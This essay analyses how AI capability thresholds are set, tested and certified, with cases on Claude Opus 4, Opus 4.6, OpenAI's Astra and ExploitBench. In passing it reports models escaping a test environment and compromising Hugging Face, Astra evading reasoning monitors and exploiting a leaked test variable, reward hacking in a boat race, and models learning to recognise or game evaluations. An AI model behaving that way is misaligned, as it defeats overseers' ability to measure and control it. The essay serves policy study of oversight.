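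Suppose a missed crossing would bring a one in a hundred chance of a disaster costing $990 billion. The expected loss, *L*, is then $9.9 billion. If the cost of needless safeguards, *C*, is $100 million, *L* is 99 times *C*, and the developer should act as soon as it puts the probability of a crossing above 1%. If *L* were only nine times *C*, the cut-off would be 10%. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not means using a cut-off of 50%, which makes sense only if a missed crossing is no worse than a needless precaution.

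Much of the disagreement about what a company should do arises because the developer and its customers pay for needless safeguards, while most of the loss from a biological attack would fall on other people. If the developer in this example expected to pay only a tenth of the loss, its own cut-off would rise from 1% to about 9%. A legislature that wants developers to use the public's cut-off has to write it into the law or make them liable for the full loss.

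The probability *p* that the model has the ability is also different from the 14% bound, which limits how often the model succeeds. To calculate *p* from the test results, the developer needs an estimate of it from before the test. Suppose its staff thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the ability, and that a model with the ability would succeed on one attempt in ten. After 20 failures, their estimate should fall to about 3%, which is still above the 1% cut-off. If they had started at 5%, it would fall to 0.6%, and they could leave the safeguards off. Two companies with different starting estimates could therefore make opposite decisions after seeing the same 20 failures and applying the same formula.

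### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, while it was still evaluating whether its older safeguards would have been enough. It did so partly because of the results of its planning trial with novices. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) also reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

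Anthropic's added safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It expected the classifiers to need moderate extra computing and to block some legitimate requests, and it offered exemptions to vetted organisations.

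Anthropic had also prepared early. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply these safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. When doubt arose about Opus 4, it had already built much of what it needed, so the precaution took less extra work. It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A reversible precaution is less of a burden than a permanent one, so a lower probability that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify it.

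Anthropic described its decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in two ways that are not quite consistent. It summarized its policy as requiring stronger safeguards whenever the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. But the same announcement calls the decision consistent with a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". A regulator could enforce the requirement, but permission to be cautious leaves the choice to the company. The announcement also gives no probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so an outsider can't tell how much doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

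Anthropic did not extend the precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same generation, because it judged that the model had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. So in 2025 the company could still rule out the threshold for one strong model, even though it could not do so for another.

### Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about a higher level of danger. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model still in development, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability, the highest level in its framework. It published the finding the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's delay as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber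 concerns.

OpenAI set stricter security requirements for its more capable models, including isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level. In August the company had not found that Astra had reached that level, and it paused only part of the work.

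A separate pause makes it harder to tell how much delay the doubt about Astra caused. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI company. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its systems. It gave both the incident and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A company dealing only with the capability finding might have lost less time.

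On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had saturated a public benchmark. In expert-led assessments, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both hardened, and produced working attacks on each. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results were broad enough.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company had therefore done most of its preparation while the rating was in doubt. If its duties had begun only once the model was found to have the ability, it could have kept using Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

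The precautions were a substantial burden. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and on 18 August a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no direct connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some work to fix their own weaknesses. A calculation that counts only the developer's expenses would leave out this last burden, which falls partly on the people the safeguards are meant to protect.

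The benefit of safeguards depends on how well they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But it also reports that when testers told the model to evade the systems monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. In the decision rule, *L* should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half the harm, the 1% cut-off rises to about 2%. When safeguards are weak, the case for using them is therefore weaker and the case for withholding the model is stronger.

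### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Between those two decisions, in early 2026, Anthropic declared a model to be below a threshold for automated AI research, though it admitted it could not cleanly rule out that the model had crossed it. A model would cross this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked remotely.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold, because Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the cut-off scores below which a rule-out would have been straightforward. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. The cut-off was a 300-fold improvement, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved 427-fold. It did so using experimental agent software, and the result was more than double what it achieved with Anthropic's standard set-up. This suggested that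 other test scores might also understate what the model could do.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

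That count was wrong because one of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a no. METR also thought people might feel pressured to give the reassuring answer when talking with the company, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

The wording of the survey question was a bigger problem. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted towards ruling out the threshold. By the decision rule, that is reasonable only if missing a crossing is no worse than taking a needless precaution. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, which is the rule's cut-off when missing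 a crossing is 99 times as bad as taking a needless precaution.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, made the same objection: a company has to rule the ability out, not just find it unlikely. He suggested that someone who sees a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold should treat it as over. He also asked how many employees would have had to answer yes to change the decision. Anthropic had set no number in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of the company's research areas. Sixteen replies would be a small sample in any case. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model has crossed a threshold, up to 17% of all employees could still think so, by the same calculation as for the 20 failed attempts. Employees can also all make the same mistake, particularly about what a model they have only just begun to use could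 do with better software.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That evidence is better than the survey, but most of it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. METR also doubted that the threshold covered the whole danger. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of the research, progress could speed up enormously even though no model had completely replaced a researcher.

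Anthropic made it less important to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. If the model had, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. At an earlier launch, Anthropic had promised to write such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 and explained that it did not want to rely solely on assessments more subjective than it would like.

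This is a good answer for Opus 4.6 because it kept the consequences of a wrong classification small. It would work less well at a threshold that requires a halt, since a company can't halt development as a precaution and carry on as usual. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt already. Thezvi supported the release but argued that Anthropic should not release its next major model without meeting the stricter safety rules for autonomy.

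*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report from that month, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

### Whether every strong model ends up covered

If models keep becoming too capable for tests to rule out an ability, a duty to act unless that ability is ruled out will eventually apply to every strong model. Anthropic had reached that point in biology by February 2026. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was either low or high, and slower studies finished too late to resolve the question. ASL-3, which Anthropic had introduced as a precaution it might later withdraw, still applied to Opus 4.6.

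A trigger that applies whenever a threshold cannot be ruled out covers more models each year, partly because the tests have become too easy. It can cover models that would give an attacker no useful help. A legislature could get nearly the same coverage from a numeric line, without paying for the tests. The trigger's one advantage for developers is that they can plan a model on the assumption that the duty will apply.

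But the "if" wording has a fault at least as serious, because the same decline in the tests would leave increasingly dangerous models without safeguards. Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by thezvi, asked whether society should wait to act until someone clearly shows that a threat can be carried out from start to finish. Someone has to bear the uncertainty, and the decision rule favours placing it on the developer whenever missing a crossing would be much the worse mistake.

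The harm from the extra coverage depends on what the duty requires. A law can require cheap safeguards when there is slight doubt and expensive ones when the evidence is stronger. The example below uses invented figures and counts only what each measure adds to the measures listed above it.

| Measure | Added cost if needless | Added harm prevented if the model has crossed | Apply when the probability exceeds |
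|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for misuse | 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Limit the riskiest functions to vetted users | 20 | 300 | 6% |
| Halt development | 500 | 300 | 63% |

If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, its developer should monitor it and limit access, but not halt. The safeguards on Opus 4 and the partial pause on Astra roughly follow this pattern. Under such a scheme, the developer of a harmless model that nobody can show is below the threshold would have to monitor it and accept some restrictions, but could still sell it for most purposes.

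Graded safeguards have weaknesses. Lighter safeguards may fail unnoticed. The commentary on Anthropic's August report mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not spotted earlier. Grading also gives a developer a reason to describe strong evidence as slight doubt, because "cannot rule out" brings a lighter duty than "has reached". And it doesn't suit all-or-nothing decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer can't add safeguards afterward, so it has to decide beforehand whether the remaining doubt is small enough.

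Competition weakens the case for the most burdensome measures. If one developer halts and a less cautious rival carries on, as Painter warned, the halt prevents less harm than it appears to, and the probability needed to justify it rises. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that after OpenAI announced its training pause in August 2026, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. The article noted that neither company was stopping. A law that applied to both would remove part of this problem, but competition from developers in other countries would remain.

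A developer may be unable to meet the highest security levels even if it is willing to. Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable but warned that stricter levels might not be, and cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If a statute required that security for every model whose most dangerous abilities a developer could not rule out, it would prohibit those models until that security became possible. A legislature might choose that result, but it would be banning models because nobody could measure their abilities well enough.

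## Fixing the test in advance

A legislature can remove much of this doubt by naming the test and the cut-off in the law. For example, it could require a developer to apply safeguards if its model scores 50% or more on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of hacking ability. The developer runs the test, and nobody has to argue about what "meaningful" means. By Kaplow's criterion this capability trigger is a rule, because its drafters settled its content before anyone trained the model. They had to make the hard judgements themselves when they chose the test and the cut-off, which took time and money.

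### When a fixed test is worth its cost

The drafters of a rule pay for the research once, and everyone who later plans around the law or applies it as an official avoids the cost of working out an answer. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule becomes cheaper after *W*/*s* applications. In Kaplow's example, thousands of small dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, so lawmakers should specify how. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, a general standard is enough because the question may never come up.

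Suppose a test-based rule costs $12 million to write, mostly for building the tasks, trying them on human experts and choosing a cut-off, while a standard costs $1 million. Applying the rule to one model costs $0.5 million, while applying the standard costs $2 million because the developer has to argue its case and the regulator has to assess it. The rule costs $11 million more to write but saves $1.5 million per model, so it becomes cheaper overall with the eighth model. The table gives the totals, in millions of dollars, for a year in which developers release 15 models.

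| Form of the law | Writing | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Rule, with one test that lasts all year | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Rule, with a new test built from scratch every four months | 36 | 7.5 | 43.5 |
| Rule, with the first test refreshed every four months for $2 million | 16 | 7.5 | 23.5 |

The number of models therefore matters less than how many of them a test can assess before it stops being useful. A test of hacking ability can realistically stay useful for four months. When *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced its benchmark on 15 May, none of the eight publicly available models tested could complete an attack in the main set-up. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%.

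Counting releases understates how often developers would use the rule. Kaplow notes that people consult the law while they plan, so they can use a rule often even when cases rarely reach a court. A developer might check dozens of unfinished versions of a model against the cut-off.

Kaplow's other condition is that the cases resemble each other. Frontier models differ in design, but a law can apply the same test to all of them, such as whether they can exploit a given flaw in a browser, much as it can apply the same test to every dry cleaner. A fixed test works less well in biology, where a new model may help in a way that no earlier model did and that no existing test covers.

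### What a named test settles

ExploitBench is about as close to a complete test protocol as anyone has published. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. For each one, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build an attack. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 steps, from running the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Software checks every step, and for the more advanced ones it uses secret values that change from run to run, so a model can't pass them by printing an answer it has seen before.

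A developer can run such a test during training and learn whether the law will apply. Two companies with identical models should get the same answer. To treat models equally, Lee and Brumley give each one 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. They point out that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under a two-hour limit in a similar benchmark. A regulator that doubts a result can repeat the test cheaply. Running Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times on all 41 flaws cost about $25,000 at the average price Lee and Brumley report.

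Fixing the test early also matters because companies can influence a regulator that waits. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what banks do before it decides how much capital they must hold. A single large bank can keep its capital low, knowing that the regulator won't later demand an expensive correction. There are only a few frontier developers, and one of them could likewise build weak safeguards and count on the regulator not to disrupt a product that millions of people already use. A rule set beforehand removes that opportunity. But the model assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the possibility that a company will game the rule, and it favors standards when the regulator is very unsure of companies' costs.

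Even ExploitBench leaves open choices that could change a legal result. Lee and Brumley combined three attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI combined five. The scoring method matters more than the number of attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% in tests by the US standards agency NIST. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it completed none of the 41 attacks, so its whole score came from partial steps. A law with a 30% cut-off would cover Kimi K3 if it counted partial steps, but not if it counted only completed attacks.

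### A perfect score

Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model had learned about the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control. Exploiting remembered flaws would help someone attack an out-of-date browser, but it is weak evidence that Astra can find flaws nobody knows about, which is the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

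OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on both sets.

| Model | Original 41 flaws | 20 recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Contamination probably accounts for only part of the drop. The new set appears to give credit only for complete attacks, and some of its flaws may not permit one. The 300-turn limit also held Sol back, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Those discoveries are more alarming than a score of 39% and more relevant to the threshold, but a law based only on the score would not count them.

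OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and Sol lower. The 50% cut-off from the start of this section would have covered both models on the original test set and neither on the new one, so an agency that replaced worn-out test items without changing the cut-off would have accidentally released both models from the duty.

Examination boards deal with a similar problem by comparing how the same candidates do on old and new papers. An agency could do this with models. A cut-off of 90% on the old set and one of 25% on the new set both separate Astra from Sol. But two models are too few for a reliable comparison, since dozens of other pairs of cut-offs would also separate them. Choosing a pair sets the legal threshold, so a power to "update the test" gives more discretion than the phrase suggests.

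New test items also go out of date. The training data of a model trained in 2027 will include descriptions of the flaws from summer 2026, so two companies that test their models a year apart need different items and are treated less equally. A government laboratory could make its items last longer by keeping them secret, provided that developers trusted it to run the test.

A test is saturated when strong models all score near the maximum. If its cut-off marks a real danger, a saturated test still correctly identifies the models that pass it as dangerous. But it cannot show which of those models has reached a higher level. OpenAI retired its two tests for High cyber ability once models had saturated them, and needed harder ones for Critical.

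Harder tests exist, but their results differ on how capable Astra is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so even experts' rankings only roughly predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. A legislature choosing among these tests in early 2026 could not have known which would still be informative by the autumn.

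### Leaked clues and copied mistakes

A test can also fail for reasons its designers did not foresee. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that only one was right. Some versions of Astra worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". Staff found the leak by reading the model's transcripts, and it contributed to their decision to retire the test. If a statute had named that test, the law would have kept relying on the flawed version until somebody amended it.

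OpenAI retired another biology test because of how it scored answers. Models had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and another AI system, not a laboratory, predicted how well each design would work. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model was improving at biology or had learned the scoring system's mistakes. If a model had learned those mistakes, its scores could keep rising without the model becoming more dangerous.

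The cut-offs for the replacement tests are precise numbers, but they depend heavily on judgement. For three of its four current tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI set cut-offs such as 0.60 and 0.75 based on a survey of 14 outside experts and its own discussions. It called setting each of these thresholds "difficult" and the approach preliminary, but the same figures would look firm in a statute.

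### Hazardous waste and diesel cars

Environmental law has relied on test-defined triggers for decades. In the United States, waste that fails a leaching test counts as toxic and is regulated as hazardous. The test imitates conditions in a household-waste landfill. A laboratory tumbles a sample in weak acid for about 18 hours and measures what dissolves. If the liquid contains at least five milligrams of lead per litre, the waste is hazardous.

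This trigger meets Kaplow's conditions far better than one for frontier AI would. Factories all over the country face the same question, lead behaves as it did in 1990, when the current test came in, and waste cannot adjust its behaviour to the test. The trigger has lasted, but it has had both faults that worry critics of AI benchmarks. Some foundries mixed iron filings into sand contaminated with lead. The iron kept the lead out of the liquid during the test, but not reliably over years in the ground, and the Environmental Protection Agency eventually banned the practice. The agency also used the test in a treatment standard for waste from aluminium smelters. The disposal site was much more alkaline than the test conditions, and far more arsenic and fluoride leached out there than the test had predicted. A federal appeals court struck down the standard in 1998.

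Volkswagen's cheating is closer to what a determined AI developer might do. American regulators tested new cars on laboratory rollers, using a published driving pattern. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. In road driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road.

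The emissions law still worked because it did not depend on the test alone. It also banned "defeat devices", which reduce the effect of pollution controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. That ban is closer to a standard, and it let regulators punish a company whose cars had passed every official test. European regulators later added road tests, which are less repeatable than laboratory tests but much harder for a car's software to recognise.

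An AI law could copy both measures by banning developers from training a model to do badly on the named test and by checking some results on tasks the developer hasn't seen. The ban would not cover every case, because a model may learn to recognise an evaluation without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test.

### Lowering the score and removing the ability

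A developer can lower its model's score to stay below a cut-off either by making the model worse at the dangerous task, which the law should welcome, or by making it worse only at the test, which the law should discourage.

Moonshot attempted the second with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company intended to publish the weights and, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), said it wanted to avoid extending what AI can do in hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown as a by-product of training, partly from security material mixed in with general data and partly from security exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

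Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each model had three attempts at each task, which was to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot therefore removed some hacking ability but still released a model far better at hacking than its last one.

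A law with a cut-off of 85% on this test would have covered the uncut version but not the released one. It would also have covered a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The difference between 81% and 85.7% probably doesn't determine whether a criminal can break into a hospital's systems. A developer that knows the cut-off has a reason to remove just enough ability to get under it.

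A regulator has some ways to tell whether a reduction in capability is real or cosmetic. If the ability is gone, scores should fall on both the named test and related tests that the developer never saw. The regulator can also check how the model responds to further training, since a model that has only learned to refuse or hold back should recover quickly after a little retraining, while one that never learned the skill has to be taught it.

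### Governance misspecification

In each of these failures, a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls governance misspecification. The paper takes the idea from AI research, where designers often reward a system for something easy to measure. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent scored more by circling through the same bonus targets, crashing and catching fire, than it could have by finishing the race.

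The article distinguishes a rule's purpose from its text and from its effect once people interpret and enforce it. A rule is misspecified when that effect fails to serve the purpose. A rule can be somewhat over-inclusive or under-inclusive without being misspecified. For example, a speed limit of 55 prevents some safe driving but is still worth having because it is simple.

Two of the article's historical cases resemble problems with capability tests. In 1992 Congress passed a home recording law that required royalties on digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape to take over, and the law excluded recordings held on computer drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, they copied music from computers, and a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover them. Technology had moved past the definition, as models move past a benchmark. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty failed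 without any such change, because the Soviet Union read its wording carefully, as the foundries with the iron filings had. The treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit.

The article recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and writing each rule's purpose into its text. A trigger based on ExploitBench could begin by stating that it exists "to identify models able to break into well-defended systems". A court could then reject a low score from a developer that had trained its model to fail the test.

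If courts used the purpose clause more widely, an honest developer whose model scored 45% could still have to argue about whether the model was dangerous, and the fixed test would no longer provide the certainty that justified it. Legislators could avoid this by letting the purpose override the score only where the developer had manipulated the result. Otherwise, an agency that found the test too lenient would have to change it for future models.

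### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles (standards, in the sense used here) rather than a fixed test, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how the companies comply. Meanwhile, governments should build their own expertise and turn more of the principles into rules as they learn. They argue that detailed rules written too early would go out of date, and that companies would follow checklists instead of thinking about the danger.

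Schuett and his colleagues list the assumptions behind the recommendation so that readers can challenge them. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that regulators find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

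The history of ExploitBench supports the first point. If a legislature had written the benchmark into law in May, the test would no longer have been useful by September, and OpenAI needed expert assessments to reach its finding on Astra.

But the same history is a problem for the second half of their plan, the move from principles to rules. That move makes sense if regulators who wait five years can write a better test. They will know more about how to build tests, but knowledge of which score is dangerous loses its value each time a test stops being useful, so they could wait indefinitely for a safe time to fix one in a rule.

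Another objection, from Kaplow, is that legislators can write a rule now and revise it later, as they do with tax codes, and people have its guidance in the meantime. A standard may change without amendment, but people find it harder to predict what it currently requires.

Schuett and his colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's and that regulators have little expertise or access to information. Under a principles-based regime, regulators have to assess arguments from companies that know far more than they do. Close oversight is meant to correct for this, but it requires expertise that regulators have little of. A regulator that can't judge whether a browser attack is novel may still be able to check whether a developer ran a required test.

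The plan allows some requirements to be more detailed than others, because Schuett and his colleagues expect the right level of detail to vary. For capability triggers, the best parts to fix first are those that go out of date slowly. A law could already specify how many attempts a model gets and require testers to use tasks made public after the model's training data ended. It could also require the developer to keep full records and let a regulator repeat the test. Whether the results meet the trigger could be left to judgement until there was a cut-off that people had reason to trust. Two developers would then produce comparable evidence, even if a regulator still had to decide what it meant.

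### Decisions that work like precedents

Judgement can also become more predictable without a new rule. Repeated, published decisions about AI models could narrow a standard's meaning, much as court decisions do for "habitable" in Korobkin's example.

OpenAI's decisions on its own models suggest how this might work. It did not rate GPT-5.6 Sol Critical for cyber ability, but it gave Astra that rating, partly because Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system. If these findings were binding on later decisions, a developer whose model could do both would know that it had crossed the threshold, even without a general definition of "many hardened systems". A developer whose model managed only the browser attack would still be unsure, but fewer cases would be in doubt.

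At present, OpenAI doesn't have to treat its next model the same way, and other companies don't have to follow its interpretation. For decisions to work as something like precedent, whoever makes them would have to publish the facts as well as the outcome, and either follow earlier decisions or explain why not. This would have to include decisions that a model is below a threshold, since developers learn where a line is from cases on both sides of it.

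Kaplow is sceptical of relying on precedent when lawmakers could announce a rule sooner. Waiting makes sense if it brings new information, but many precedents rest on little new information, and one case supplies only one data point. Commissioning a study is usually a better way to learn. Decisions about frontier AI also become outdated quickly, though a decision about what a model did stays relevant longer than a benchmark score. In three years, people will still understand the significance of a model breaking into a fully updated browser, but few people will remember what a score of 39% on a particular set of flaws was supposed to show.

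In some areas of law, a company can ask for a ruling before it acts instead of waiting for a dispute. A frontier developer could submit its test results before release and ask whether the law covers its model. The published ruling would guide the next company with a similar model. This method suits an industry with few firms, where mistakes can have serious consequences, as long as the ruling arrives before the release date.

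## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A company can get a ruling before release only if somebody has the authority to give one. Certification is the authoritative decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Today the developer normally makes that decision about its own model. Outside evaluators sometimes check the decision, and in June 2026 the US government ordered a separate process for classifying models by their hacking ability.

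When a threshold condition is as open as "many hardened systems", the certifier largely decides what it means. It therefore matters how well the certifier understands the tests, how much of the evidence it can see, what it stands to gain from either answer and who can overrule it.

### The developer's own chain of command

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and sends its recommendations to what the company calls its leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

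The advisory group depends on the leadership it advises, which appoints its members and chair and chooses whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". That is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a chief executive act before the group reports an unwelcome finding.

OpenAI's framework is unclear about who makes the final decision that a model has crossed a threshold. In the passage on thresholds, the advisory group determines whether a model has crossed one and recommends safeguards accordingly, which suggests that the leadership can reject the safeguards but not the finding. But an appendix gives the leadership "all final decisions". If the group rated a model Critical and the chief executive disagreed, OpenAI would have to halt development only if the group's finding were final. A statute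 that attached duties to "the developer's determination" would need to specify who within the company makes it.

Directors can reverse a decision only if they know that somebody disputed it. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. But a warning about a capability rating would end up with executives, so these routes depend on executives listening. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

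Anthropic's approval process has fewer steps. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report that contains the company's argument. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, can ask for an outside review of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition and should at least do so next time. OpenAI also treats outside testing as optional, and arranges it when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

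Developers still have two advantages over other certifiers. They know how they trained the model, and they can test unfinished versions at any time. OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on Astra while the model was in development, and an outsider without permanent access would have found out later.

Companies have worse incentives, since one that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards and may lose sales. The Astra decision proves that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed despite the cost. But the decision is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because customers also learn from a Critical rating that the model is exceptionally capable. Findings that a model falls just below a threshold are the real test of a company's honesty, and they attract much less attention.

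### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review covered Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic gave METR non-public material for it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

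Those two findings would have different legal effects. If a law required safeguards only for dangerous models, METR's agreement about the risk would help Anthropic. If it required safeguards unless the developer had ruled out the danger, a developer with an inadequate argument would still have to provide them, even for a harmless model. METR had no power to impose either result. It published its review on 8 May, after customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months.

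The review gave Anthropic a reason to improve its report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both versions lets readers see whether the reviewer softened its criticism after hearing from the company. METR also promised another update if the public report changed in ways that affected its opinions. METR (2026) had used the same procedure in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model would covertly work against its users. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of that report.

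A reviewer who starts from a company's argument also starts from the evidence the company chose to collect. METR could point out that Anthropic's survey offered no answer below "unlikely", but it couldn't go back and ask the staff a better question before the release. An evaluator can avoid this by making its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to rely on METR for that judgment, rather than on the company that wanted the redactions.

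### The UK institute's tests of Astra

AISI also built its own test, the Zero Energy range, which simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for attackers in its earlier ranges but planted none in this one (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

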